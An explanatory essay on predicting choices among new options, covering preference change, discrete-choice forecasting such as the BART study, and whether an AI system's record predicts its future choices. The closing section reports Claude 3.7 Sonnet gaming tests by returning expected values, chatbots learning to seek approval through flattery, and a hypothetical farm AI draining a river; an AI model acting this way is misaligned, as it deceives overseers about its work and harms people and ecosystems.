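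Suppose an hour-long concert gives a novice one unit of enjoyment and an experienced listener four, and each values an hour of their time at $20. A unit of enjoyment then costs the novice $20 and the experienced listener $5. If both value a unit at $10, only the experienced listener will go. After years of practice the novice may start going too, and her taste will seem to have changed. In Stigler and Becker's terms, she values enjoyment as much as before but has become better at getting it from music.

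This seriously challenges the third premise. Anna's choices may already show how much she wants quiet, warmth and company, and a houseboat is just a new way of getting them. To predict her choice, we would need to find out how much of each a houseboat provides, but nothing more about what she wants.

But we would also need to know that our list of wants was complete. If Anna hates the houseboat, a follower of Stigler and Becker can say that it was noisier than she expected, or that she had always wanted solid ground and every flat had supplied it. Because their view can explain either result afterwards, it does not help us predict whether she will like the houseboat. Stigler and Becker presented it as a policy for research and accepted that nobody could prove it directly. It is a good policy for someone tempted to explain every puzzle by a change of taste, but it gives a forecaster little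 reason to be confident about how people will respond when a feature of their options varies for the first time. Strohmaier and Messerli allow that the traditional view might be right and only our information changes, but they argue that some fundamental preferences do change, as when a child who wanted to be a firefighter comes to prefer accountancy.

### Changing answers to an old question

People sometimes change their minds even when the options stay the same. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to decide which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight listed features, including life expectancy after the transplant, number of dependent children, drinking habits and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 pairs, six of which came up twice in every session. The results cover 404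 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks.

When people saw the same pair repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were split more evenly.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. For some people, the models grew simpler over time and depended more on a single feature. For others, the weights changed from session to session. The researchers could not tell from the answers alone whether a change came from reflection or from fatigue. They want to train AI systems to follow people's moral judgements, and a designer of such a system would want to respect changes that come from reflection and ignore those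 that come from fatigue.

New options caused none of this instability, because the repeated pairs were identical and all eight features varied from the start. Even a person who gave the same answers in every session would have given no evidence of how they would weigh a ninth feature, such as whether the kidney came from a pig.

The two problems lead to different kinds of error. Suppose someone's answer to a question about a pair of patients varies at random and favours the first patient 85 per cent of the time. Even the best forecast will be wrong 15 per cent of the time, but a researcher can estimate that error rate by repeating the question. Repeating old questions doesn't show how often forecasts about the pig kidney will be wrong. Keswani and colleagues found that predictions for the least stable people tended to get worse over time, so a forecaster may face both problems at once. However,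 they studied laypeople making imaginary decisions over a few days, and surgeons who make such decisions for years may be steadier.

### When the terms of a preference break down

So far, the new option has added a new respect in which to compare options, such as whether they float on water. A new option can also undermine the terms people use to state their existing preferences. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls this *model splintering*. In *Beyond the human training distribution*, he imagines an AI system that runs a company and has learned from examples of good and bad business decisions. The system makes partly conscious teddy bears, grown in part from human brain tissue, to act as personal assistants. The government bans the bears, and the company closes. The shareholders, who own the only bears in existence, gain status and devoted helpers.

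Armstrong expects most readers to want more time and information before judging this. He describes it as outside the *human training distribution*, his name for the real and imagined situations about which people have firm or vague preferences. The distribution covers more than the options people have chosen between in the past, since people can have views about things they have only read about, and it has no sharp boundary.

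His *Reward splintering for AI design* applies the idea to happiness. In everyday life the word covers several things that usually occur together, such as a pleasant feeling, smiling, saying that one is happy, and being a creature whose experience continues over time. But they don't always occur together. A person with paralysed face muscles can be happy without smiling. It is less clear whether the word applies to someone who can't form new memories, and it doesn't seem to apply to a program that prints "I am happy" forever. Someone who only wants to describe the world can invent new words for these unusual cases. But if we want to increase happiness, then when we decide what the word includes, we also decide whose happiness counts.

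Suppose a person's past choices show that she gives happiness a weight of 5, and pleasant feelings (f) and satisfaction with life (s) were equal in every option she faced. Then any utility of the form a × f + b × s fits her choices if a + b = 5. When a new option raises f and lowers s, or the reverse, her choice depends on how the 5 is divided between a and b, which her past choices don't show.

Sometimes an old concept has one obvious successor. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong gives the example of energy, which survived the arrival of relativity. "Temperature" split into two concepts, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of hot or cold. His moral example is the move from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which he regards as a successful extension of an old value to new conditions. That step is easier to see in hindsight.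 Many people who accepted the original sentence denied that it had this consequence, and someone who knew only their earlier choices could hardly have predicted which reading would prevail.

Armstrong also gives the example of a person in the 1980s who was a Croatian, a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. These loyalties could go together while Yugoslavia existed. When it broke up, the person had to choose between them, and their earlier life may not have settled which mattered most to them.

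Armstrong denies that there is a "true essence of human value" that determines how people's values extend to new cases. How people extend them may depend on which analogy occurs to them first or how they heard about the case. But he thinks they usually do it in "non-stupid" ways. Few people, for instance, would conclude that hacking the display of a company's share price is the moral thing to do. Armstrong's claim is a sensible reason to expect new judgements to fall within some range, but he supports it with examples rather than a count of successes and failures. He also accepts that people sometimes extend their values into outright evil.

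### Agreement that ends at the extremes

Two people can use different versions of a concept for years without noticing. Alexander (2018), in *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, begins by noting that the person with the strongest grip seldom has the strongest arm, although grip and arm strength are closely related. If both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.8, the strongest grip in a town of 30,000 people will be about 4 standard deviations above average. We should expect that person's arm strength to be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and about 20 people in the town to have stronger arms.

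Happiness works similarly in his account. Everyone agrees that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. But Scandinavian countries come first when surveys ask people to rate their lives, while Latin American countries come first when surveys ask about positive emotions. People who learned the word "happy" from clear cases may therefore disagree about which region is happier. A table shows how this can happen. Ruth gives feelings a weight of 0.4 and satisfaction 0.6, while Sam gives feelings 0.6 and satisfaction 0.4.

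| Life | Feelings | Satisfaction | Ruth's total | Sam's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary, poor | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ordinary, good | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| new, blissful | 10 | 4 | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| new, fulfilled | 5 | 9 | 7.4 | 6.6 |

Ruth and Sam give every ordinary life the same score, and then rank the two new lives in opposite orders.

Alexander thinks that moral views diverge at the extremes, as arm strength and grip strength do, but more severely. The person with the strongest arm in town still has a good grip. Utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, agree with religious believers that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But given unlimited power, one sort of utilitarian might fill the universe with blissful drugged rats, which the believer would find abominable. Alexander adds that the conflict also arises within one person. His own morality seems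 to demand that he follow all the views at once, so an outcome that satisfies one perfectly and violates another repels him.

Alexander's argument depends on cases where qualities that used to go together conflict. These cases are hard because people must trade one quality against another on a scale that nobody has faced. Ruth and Sam would still agree that a new life with 10 for both feelings and satisfaction beats all the others, however extreme it is. So a forecaster can rely on old preferences when a new option is better in every way people care about, as long as it doesn't also give them something new to care about.

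### Asking people about the new option

A forecaster who can't tell how Ruth will choose might describe the new lives and ask her. The AI researcher Rohin Shah suggested something like this for AI systems. As Armstrong describes the proposal in *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?*, a well-motivated system would explain the options and their consequences clearly and ask people what they prefer, so it need not work out human values for itself. If the answer depended on the wording, the system would ask people how they wanted the question worded.

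Armstrong replies that asking good questions already requires much of the knowledge the answers are supposed to provide. It is usually a waste of time for a robot to ask "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?", but the question is vital if a cat is sitting between the robot and the wall. To know when to ask, what to mention and which wordings are manipulative, the system must know what people care about. He adds in *Reward splintering for AI design* that if a system can predict the answer to each possible wording, it effectively chooses the answer when it chooses the question.

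A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that Alice can help Bob without knowing how he would extend his values to every new situation. The commenter thought she could even help an alien, though she would make some mistakes. Armstrong doubted this, because Alice would project human assumptions onto the alien unless she understood how it thinks. The commenter replied that she could work that out first, and be very cautious until she had.

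The commenter's argument is stronger for everyday help, since a considerate person can ask useful questions without a complete theory of someone else's values. Armstrong's worry is more convincing when the questioner has great power over the answer, or when there is no answer yet. If asked carefully, Anna will reveal her existing dislike of boats, but she can't know how a home feels before she has lived in it. If she constructs her preference as she answers, a different careful question might have produced a different preference. When a choice would transform her, she can report only what she wants now.

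### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's thought experiment in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is a good test of the argument. A machine can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Once inside, you will believe it is all really happening. Nozick thought that people would refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. The philosopher Dan Weijers later put a version of the case to students, and 84 per cent refused.

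The second premise fits this case very well. In ordinary life, having a friend and having the experience of a friend nearly always come together. Someone's past choices may show that she values friendship, but not whether she values the friend or only the experience. The machine is the first option that offers the experience without the friend. Trying it would not help her much to find out which she values, because inside it she would not know that she was comparing anything.

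In *If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along by mistake, and that they could either stay or return to their real lives. Different groups read different descriptions of those lives.

| What the students learned about their real life | Chose to stay in the machine |
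|---|---|
| They are prisoners in a maximum-security prison. | 87% |
| Nothing | 46% |
| They are multimillionaire artists in Monaco. | 50% |

If contact with reality mattered to people as much as Nozick's case suggests, far more of them should have left the machine, especially for a life in Monaco. De Brigard attributed the results to status quo bias, in which people refuse to enter or leave the machine because either would mean giving up the life they know.

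The word "bias" may be unfair. A student loses everyone she remembers if she leaves the machine, but not if she declines to enter it, so a person who cares about keeping her own life can consistently refuse both to leave and to enter. Alternatively, the students may have had no view about machines before De Brigard asked, and his description of the starting point may have shaped the view they constructed. His figures fit both explanations, and they come from small groups of students answering a question about an imaginary situation.

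The students' answers show which predictions someone could have made from ordinary choices. Hardly anyone wants to go to prison, which was enough to predict that most students in the first group would stay in the machine, even though none of them had ever faced one. Students who learned nothing about their real lives could not choose on that basis, and they divided almost evenly.

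## Predicting choices among options nobody has had

Transport planners have to predict how many people will use a railway before it exists. They know how people travel now, but those choices may not determine what people will choose once the railway is available, even if nothing about it is unfamiliar.

Suppose a commuter prefers a 20-minute journey to a 30-minute one and a 30-minute journey to a 50-minute one, and has always chosen accordingly. Two utility functions fit her record equally well:

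| Journey | First utility function | Second utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 10 | 10 |
| 30 minutes | 4 | 6 |
| 50 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| 20 or 50 minutes, equally likely | 5 | 5 |

The two functions predict the same choice from every menu of journeys with fixed times. Then a company introduces a bus that takes 20 minutes on half of all days and 50 minutes on the rest. If the commuter goes by average utility, this bus is worth 5 to her under either function, but she will give up her 30-minute train for it only under the first. Anna's choice about the houseboat was hard to predict because the houseboat had a new feature, whereas this commuter has made journeys of both lengths many times. Her past choices showed how she ranks the three journeys but not how far apart their utilities are, and the unreliable bus is the first option for which that matters.

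### Which differences matter

Computer scientists meet the same problem when they want a program to learn a task by watching someone do it. They describe the person's aims with a *reward function*, which gives a number to each step from one situation to another, and assume the person tries to make the total high. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward functions remain indistinguishable no matter how much data a researcher collects. They count this ambiguity as harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result for that purpose. The ambiguity between the commuter's two utility functions is therefore harmless for predicting choices among journeys with fixed times, but not for predicting choices that involve the unreliable bus.

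One harmless kind of ambiguity is *potential shaping*, which assigns any number Φ(s) to each situation s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from s to s′. The discount rate γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. For example, a commuter goes from home to the station and then to work, where the trip ends and Φ is zero. Shaping adds γΦ(station) − Φ(home) to the reward for the first step and −Φ(station) to the reward for the second. The second reward is multiplied by γ because it comes one step later, so the station terms cancel and leave −Φ(home). This is the same for every route she could take from home, so the best route stays the best, even if someone builds a new line.

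A second kind is harmless only while conditions stay the same. When an action can turn out in several ways, only its average reward affects the choice. Suppose rail passengers find a seat on half of all days. A person who values a seated journey at 10 and a standing one at 0 will then make the same choices as a person who values both at 5, so their choices can't reveal the difference. If driving is worth 7 to each of them, both will drive. If the railway then adds enough carriages for everyone to get a seat, the first person will switch to the train, which is now worth 10 to her, while the second will keep driving.

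Skalse and colleagues also point out that this second kind of change can give impossible steps any reward. A trip on a line that does not exist is an impossible step, so its reward has no effect on what people do today, but it determines who uses the line once it opens.

### What people want and how they err

These results assume that people reliably choose what they want most, or fail to do so in some known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function and a *planner*. The planner turns any reward function into behaviour, and it includes all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. A researcher sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts.

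Suppose a researcher knew what a person would do in every situation the environment contains, which is more than anyone could know in practice. Every possible reward function would still fit that behaviour. The one-line proof is that for any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour.

Suppose Ben takes the bus to work every day although driving is quicker. Their argument allows at least three odd accounts of him:

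- The only thing he wants at any moment is to do whatever he in fact does, and he never makes a mistake.
- He wants to avoid whatever he in fact does, and he always picks the option he likes least.
- He wants nothing at all, and takes the bus out of pure routine.

A sensible observer would reject these three accounts in favour of something like "he wants to get to work quickly but overestimates the traffic". Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity, the natural justification for this choice and one used in replies to Goodman's riddle, favours the wrong accounts. Any account that fits must contain enough information to generate all of Ben's behaviour, so none can be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. The three odd accounts add almost nothing to such a description, while the sensible one is longer because it also has to separate his aims from his particular biases. A sensible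 account can also be changed by reversing the sign of the rewards and having the planner seek the lowest total instead of the highest. The result is about equally simple and attributes exactly the opposite wishes to him.

As with Solomonoff induction, the ranking depends on the language used to measure simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that a contrived language could make the sensible account the shortest, but that is no reason to think an ordinary language would.

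The theorem is a much bigger problem for someone who wants to help Ben than for someone who wants to predict his choices. A helper who gets the sign of his reward function wrong will work against him. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result that, whatever a helper does, the loss under some reward function is at least half the greatest possible. A forecaster doesn't need to know the sign, because seeking the lowest of the reversed numbers leads to the same choices as seeking the highest of the originals. This also holds for a new option if its number is reversed too.

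A forecaster needs to separate a person's preferences from their mistakes when something new could correct the mistakes. Suppose Ben takes the bus to work. If he does so because he overestimates the traffic, he will start driving once a free app shows him the roads, but if he does so because he likes reading on the bus, the app won't change his choice. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what someone wants requires *normative assumptions*, such as what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone cannot supply them. They add that people often agree about when others are being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions.

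### New goods as bundles of familiar characteristics

Economists who forecast demand usually assume explicitly that people choose what serves them best, apart from differences in taste that look random from outside. They also need a way to assign a value to something nobody has bought. Kelvin Lancaster supplied one in 1966 by proposing that people want the characteristics of goods rather than the goods themselves, so a new good is a new bundle of characteristics they already know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* illustrates this idea with someone choosing between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks. Her preference depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. The entry adds that it is very difficult to establish how goods produce what people want from them.

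For a railway, the characteristics might be minutes, dollars and the distance to the station. Commuters already trade these off when they choose between cars and buses. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, recalls how he turned this into a forecasting method from the mid-1960s onwards, drawing on earlier work in psychology. People with different tastes choose differently even when they face the same options, so his method predicts probabilities. Each option's utility is the sum of V, which the forecaster calculates from its characteristics, and a random term for everything the forecaster hasn't measured. If the random terms are independent and follow a certain bell-like curve, the probability that someone chooses option i is

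e^(V of i) ÷ (the sum of e^V over all the options on the menu).

LibreTexts' *Choice Modeling* attributes the quick spread of the *logit model* partly to cities planning transit systems they had no experience with.

Suppose past choices between cars and buses gave V = −0.05 × minutes − 0.4 × dollars. One more minute then counts as much as 12.5 cents. The model can use these weights to value a train that has not yet run.

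| Option | Minutes | Cost | V | Share before the train | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 30 | $4.00 | −3.10 | 50% | 29% |
| Bus | 50 | $1.50 | −3.10 | 50% | 29% |
| Train | 35 | $2.50 | −2.75 | – | 42% |

The calculation assumes that commuters care only about the train's time and cost. If they also like or dislike trains as such, the forecaster faces the houseboat problem again. Lancaster's idea solves it only for goods whose important characteristics have all varied before.

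The formula has a second weakness when the new option closely resembles an old one. *Nested logit*, a set of lecture notes by Bierlaire, gives the example of a choice between a car and a red bus that take equally long, where only travel time counts. Each gets half the trips. Then a company adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. All three options have the same V, so the model gives each a third of the trips. It therefore predicts that one driver in three will switch to a bus just because a second colour is available. One would expect the car to keep its half and the two buses to get a quarter each.

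The error comes from assuming that the random terms are independent. Under the formula, the ratio of car trips to red-bus trips is e^(V of car) ÷ e^(V of red bus), whatever other options are available, so a new option must draw the same proportion of trips from both. But someone who avoids the red bus because buses make him sick will also avoid the blue one.

The *nested logit* model repairs this by grouping similar options. When all three options have the same V, the two buses together get a share of

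2^λ ÷ (1 + 2^λ),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower the more alike the buses are. With λ = 1 they get two thirds, as in the ordinary model. With λ = 0.5 they get 59 per cent, and as λ approaches zero their share approaches the expected half.

The forecaster cannot estimate λ from data collected before the blue bus arrived, because with only one bus in the group the share is 1^λ ÷ (1 + 1^λ), which is a half for every λ. When the new option differs only in its coat of paint, common sense is enough to choose λ. Choosing it for a train is harder, because a train resembles a bus in some ways and a car in others, and the forecast depends on which resemblance matters more to passengers.

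### The forecast for BART

McFadden wanted what he calls an "acid test" of his method. The Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), an electric railway still under construction around San Francisco in the early 1970s, would provide one. Planners then mostly used *gravity models*, which divide a city into zones and predict the traffic between two zones from their sizes and the travel time between them, much as gravity depends on mass and distance. These models are of little use for predicting how people will use a kind of transport that does not exist yet, because they don't describe how a person chooses between ways of travelling.

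McFadden's team surveyed individual travellers in 1972 and again, on a larger scale, in 1973. They fitted a model to the choices these people made before BART and used it to predict how they would travel to work once BART was running. In 1975 they interviewed the people from the larger survey again.

| Way of travelling to work | Predicted share | Actual share | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
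| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.1 too high |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | 2.7 too high |
| Shared car | 22.9% | 21.7% | 1.2 too high |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | 4.1 too low |

The official 1973 forecast was that BART would carry about 15 per cent of work trips. McFadden describes it as a loose gravity calculation "with a dollop of BART boosterism". The railway's planners were about as far off on rider numbers. ACCESS Magazine (2016) reports that they initially expected 258,500 riders in 1975 and got 131,400.

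The forecast for BART was accurate to within a tenth of a percentage point partly by luck. For the three familiar ways of travelling, the model was wrong by between 1.2 and 4.1 points. An average error of that size on BART would have made the forecast wrong by more than 40 per cent of the railway's actual traffic, though still far better than the official figure. McFadden writes that "to some extent, we were right for the wrong reasons". The model overestimated how far people would walk to a station, and so underestimated the importance of getting there by car or bus. It also predicted too many bus trips.

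He concludes from this that forecasters do better if they also ask people detailed questions about hypothetical choices, because the answers show how people perceive the new product. He also accepts that perceptions of unfamiliar options are volatile and depend on context. But he thinks simple models of self-interest are often roughly right anyway, since people learn rules that keep them from straying too far from their own interests, such as adding up the distances on a map instead of trusting their eyes. This is plausible for a daily commute, which gives people hundreds of chances to correct a mistake, but less so for something they choose once.

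### Relations that survive the change

McFadden's forecast depended on commuters making the same trade-off between time and money in 1975 as they had before the trains came. Jacob Marschak had examined this kind of condition in 1953 with the example of a firm facing a tax. Suppose a firm has never paid tax and has recorded its profit at several levels of output, and the government then announces a tax of $4 per unit.

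| Units sold | Recorded profit | Profit after the new tax |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $27 | $15 |
| 4 | $32 | $16 |
| 5 | $35 | $15 |
| 6 | $36 | $12 |

The firm can work out that the tax will lower its best output from six units to four, even though it has never faced the tax. If taxes had stayed the same, its recorded profits would have been enough, and it would not have needed to know what determined them. To allow for the change, it needs to know exactly how the tax enters the calculation, and its costs and its customers' demand must stay as they were.

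Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that the second condition often fails in economic policy, because people adjust their plans when the policy changes. One of his examples was household spending. If households spread any gain evenly over ten years, a lasting raise of $1,000 a year lets them spend $1,000 more each year, but a single payment of $1,000 lets them spend only about $100 more a year. A forecaster whose data contain only lasting raises would then overestimate the first-year effect of a one-off tax rebate tenfold. The relation between income and spending was accurate as long as the old conditions lasted, like the chicken's relation between mornings and food.

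This argument, known as the *Lucas critique*, led many economists to base forecasts on people's tastes and on what firms are technically able to produce, in the hope that a new policy would not change either. Invariance methods, which compare past settings, can support that hope only for the kinds of change that occurred in those settings. The hope is weakest for the options discussed in the previous section, because people may not yet have formed tastes for them.

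In 2007, James Heckman and Edward Vytlacil distinguished three tasks: measuring what a past intervention did, predicting what it would do somewhere else, and predicting the effects of an intervention nobody has ever tried. The third requires more than stable relations. If drivers respond to fuel prices next year as they did last year, a forecaster can predict the effect of a new fuel tax, provided drivers treat it like any other price rise. The forecaster can't use that relation alone to predict the effect of a ban on driving every second day, because the ban isn't a change in price. To predict the effect of a new intervention, the forecaster must also assume how it relates to something that varied in the data.

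Forecasters can also check how accurate earlier forecasts of the same sort were. According to Transfers Magazine (2019), Don Pickrell found in 1989 that forecasts for the ten federally funded urban rail projects then operating in the United States exceeded actual ridership by an average of 65 per cent. An official given a new forecast of 33,000 riders might therefore divide it by 1.65 and plan for 20,000. This works if the new project's planners made their forecast much as the earlier planners did. Lucas's point applies here too, because planners who expect the official to divide their forecast can inflate it first.

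### Theory against flexible learning

A machine learning program can instead find patterns in people's choices without any theory of what they want. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, notes that such programs can now predict bargaining, choices under uncertainty and people's future jobs and wages better than classic economic models. That advantage may not last when the options are new.

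*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) tested this on gambles, using data from 44 groups of people in 14 earlier papers. Each participant had stated the certain sum they valued as much as a gamble with two possible prizes. The researchers compared two theories with two flexible methods. *Expected utility* theory averages the utilities of the prizes, weighted by their probabilities. *Cumulative prospect theory* also assumes that people may distort the probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. The flexible methods were a random forest and kernel regression, which gives the most weight to the most similar gambles in its data.

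When the researchers fitted and tested each method on the same group, the flexible methods beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. Prospect theory's error was on average only 6 per cent larger than the random forest's. They then fitted each method to one group, tested it on another, and divided its error by the smallest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted to the new group directly. The middle 90 per cent of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. So the forest often did as well as the theory in a new group, but when it did badly, its error was much larger.

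Andrews and colleagues tested whether the flexible methods had picked up quirks of the people they learned from. They used 30 groups from different countries, nearly all of which had faced the same 27 gambles, and found that the raw errors of the theories and the flexible methods were indistinguishable. In the terms of the first section, the flexible methods handled concept shift, where the people change, about as well as the theories did, but had trouble with covariate shift, where the gambles change.

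A small example of theirs shows why. Someone values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Expected utility theory can fit this if z dollars have a utility of z^0.576, because half of 10^0.576 equals 3^0.576. A simple decision tree can also fit it by predicting $3 for every gamble. If another person values the same gamble at $4, both predictions are wrong by $1. The predictions differ for a gamble that pays $20 with a probability of one tenth and $10 otherwise, which someone values at $11. The theory predicts just under $11, while the tree still predicts $3, less than the smallest amount the gamble can pay.

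The theory's success here depends little on the precise exponent, because any rule that places the value of a gamble between its worst and best prizes would have predicted at least $10. The tree lacked this general constraint and could not have learned it from one observation.

The larger data set also suggests that theory helped most when the data covered a narrow range of gambles. In three of the groups, every gamble had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied, so a flexible method had no evidence about how a different prize would affect people's choices. The researchers estimated that the forest's error was about 5.5 times prospect theory's when the methods were fitted to one of those three groups, and 1.4 times when they were fitted to one of the others. The gap also narrowed when the methods were fitted to three groups at a time instead of one.

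All of this concerns gambles for money, where theorists have had decades to find a good formula. Andrews and colleagues also treat each new group as a random draw from the same pool as the old ones. They acknowledge that the periods before and after a new policy, such as the opening of BART, are unlikely to meet that assumption. Their method can still estimate the likely error if a forecaster has forecasts and outcomes for a collection of earlier policies.

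### A general model of human choice

If breadth of data can make up for a lack of theory, the obvious step is to learn from many kinds of choice at once. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) did this with a language model in *Centaur*, which *Nature* published in 2025. They started from Llama 3.1 70B, a model already trained on an enormous amount of text, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts contain more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people. The further training adjusted only a small set of added weights and left the original model's weights fixed.

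Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not learned from, generally better than models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiment. Binz and colleagues then altered the tasks. One test changed the cover story, so that participants travelled by magic carpet instead of by spaceship. Another offered three slot machines, where the training data had offered two. A third used logical reasoning problems, a subject the training experiments had not covered. In all three, Centaur predicted people's answers better than the original Llama did.

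These tests go further than most comparisons between theories and flexible methods, but some involve more novelty than others. The magic carpet test changes only the story, which participants probably also ignored. The third slot machine changes the available options, but only by adding another machine of a familiar type. The logical reasoning test is the most novel of the three and the hardest to interpret, because Llama may have been trained on many such problems, and perhaps on accounts of how people answer them, before Binz and colleagues began their work.

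Centaur also uses a participant's earlier choices in the session to predict the next one. It can therefore learn a person's habits during a new task, much as a player can learn an ARC-AGI-3 game by playing it. But someone forecasting how many people will use a new railway in its first week has no data on earlier rides to learn from.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises a different, theoretical concern. It accepts that Centaur predicts remarkably well, and describes how the model's internal representations appear to become more like human behaviour during training. But Binz and colleagues also put Centaur forward as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, and treat its success in reproducing behaviour as a sign that it works in some respects as people do. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is a reason for caution about that inference, because even a complete record of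 behaviour fits many different accounts of what produced it.

A forecaster can accept that as long as the rival accounts predict the same choices. Testing whether they do for an option unlike anything in the 160 experiments requires predicting choices before anyone has made one. McFadden ran such a test, making his forecast for BART before any of the commuters in his survey had taken the train.

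## Whether an AI system's record predicts what it will choose with new options

McFadden had to use commuters' trips and survey answers to infer what they wanted. The developers of an AI system also have a record of its behaviour, and they know how they trained it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this information is not enough to predict what a system would choose once it had many more options. Their main concern is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and their best-known example is about dessert.

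### The ice cream argument

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an alien who had studied human evolution closely but had never seen a supermarket would not predict ice cream. The alien would know that our ancestors got energy from fat and sugar and needed salt, and would correctly predict that people like fatty, sweet and salty food. But raw bear fat with honey and flakes of salt fits that description at least as well as ice cream does. A half-and-half mixture of animal fat and honey has more than twice as much fat and more than twice as much sugar as ice cream.

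*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, explains how this gap arises:

1. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate nutritious food.
2. They had to eat long before they could understand nutrition. Genes that linked certain tastes to pleasure were much easier for selection to find than genes for caring about nutrition itself.
3. In the ancestral environment sweet things were usually nutritious, so sweetness was a good *proxy*, or stand-in, for nutrition.
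4. People later invented foods that separate the two, and many now prefer food that harms them.

Beavers are a simpler case. They plug holes when they hear running water, but the supplement describes studies in which they ignored visible leaks that researchers had silenced. Someone who had watched beavers only on ordinary streams would have concluded that they repair leaks.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to similarly strengthen whatever most easily improves a system's score. If people rate a chatbot's answers and tend to like flattery, a chatbot that tries to help users will get nearly the same ratings as one that tries to win their approval. Yudkowsky and Soares think current chatbots have learned something closer to winning approval.

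They argue that we cannot tell what an AI system will choose among options its training never included, either from what the training selected for or from the choices the system has made so far.

The ice cream example supports only the claim about training, because the alien in it has never watched anybody eat. An alien who had offered our ancestors a few hundred different foods might have noticed that they liked smooth textures, or cold drinks on hot days, and come much closer to predicting that we would like ice cream.

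The supplement defends the claim about the record separately, in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* An AI that wants to help and an AI with odder drives that usually coincide with helping would both behave well in typical cases. The problem is the same as with Anna's houseboat, with good behaviour in place of rent payments. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore look at unusual cases, including one involving Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The model sometimes got its code through a test by returning the value the test expected, without solving the problem. Since a working program also passes its tests, nobody could have told from the model's ordinary successes whether its training had taught it to aim for working programs or for passing tests.

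Both claims matter mainly if a system's options change. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they will. Almost everything we eat would have seemed extreme to our ancestors, and a superintelligence would likewise face new options, some of which it would have invented. They also expect extreme choices for a mathematical reason, which is that when someone maximises a linear quantity within linear limits, there is always a best solution at a corner of the permitted region.

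Suppose a system runs a farm and values only the crop, which grows in proportion to the water it receives. If its pump can draw at most 10 per cent of a river, the system draws 10 per cent and the fish survive. Given a pump that can draw the whole river, it does so. If drawing 10 per cent does the fish no harm, a system that also cared about fish would have left the same record with the small pump.

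### A test with real bear fat

In November 2025, a participant at Inkhaven, a gathering of bloggers, bought a jar of bear fat and served it to the others with honey and flaky salt, on bread or crackers. The blogger used rendered rather than raw fat to avoid parasites. About ten people came, and six filled in a survey that asked for marks out of ten.

| Taster | Bear fat with honey and salt | Ice cream |
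|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 6 | 7 | 9 |

Three people rated ice cream higher, two rated the bear fat higher and one gave both full marks. Both foods averaged 8.5.

The blogger, who thought the snack deserved a 6 or 7, gave several reasons for caution. The tasters had chosen to try bear fat and had stayed long enough to fill in a form, and they may have enjoyed the novelty. They were also comparing something they had just eaten with a memory of ice cream. The snack was made with expensive salt and local honey, while the ice cream they remembered may have been ordinary. Scores from six such people cannot show which food most of us would prefer, but they suggest that the alien's guess was less absurd than it sounds.

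Some readers replied that taste does not explain what shops sell. Farmers can keep cows but not bears, and sugar from plants is cheaper than honey. Cream is also fat dispersed in water, which is easier to digest in quantity than pure fat. An alien who spent five minutes considering what people can cheaply produce and safely eat would have ruled out bear fat. Yudkowsky was unconvinced, and asked why nobody was betting on the snack's commercial success if a third of the tasters really preferred it to ice cream. Someone answered that it would be hard to find enough bears to supply even a food truck. These explanations are easy to think of for people who already know about ice cream, and one reader asked for a similar prediction about something the forecaster did not already know.

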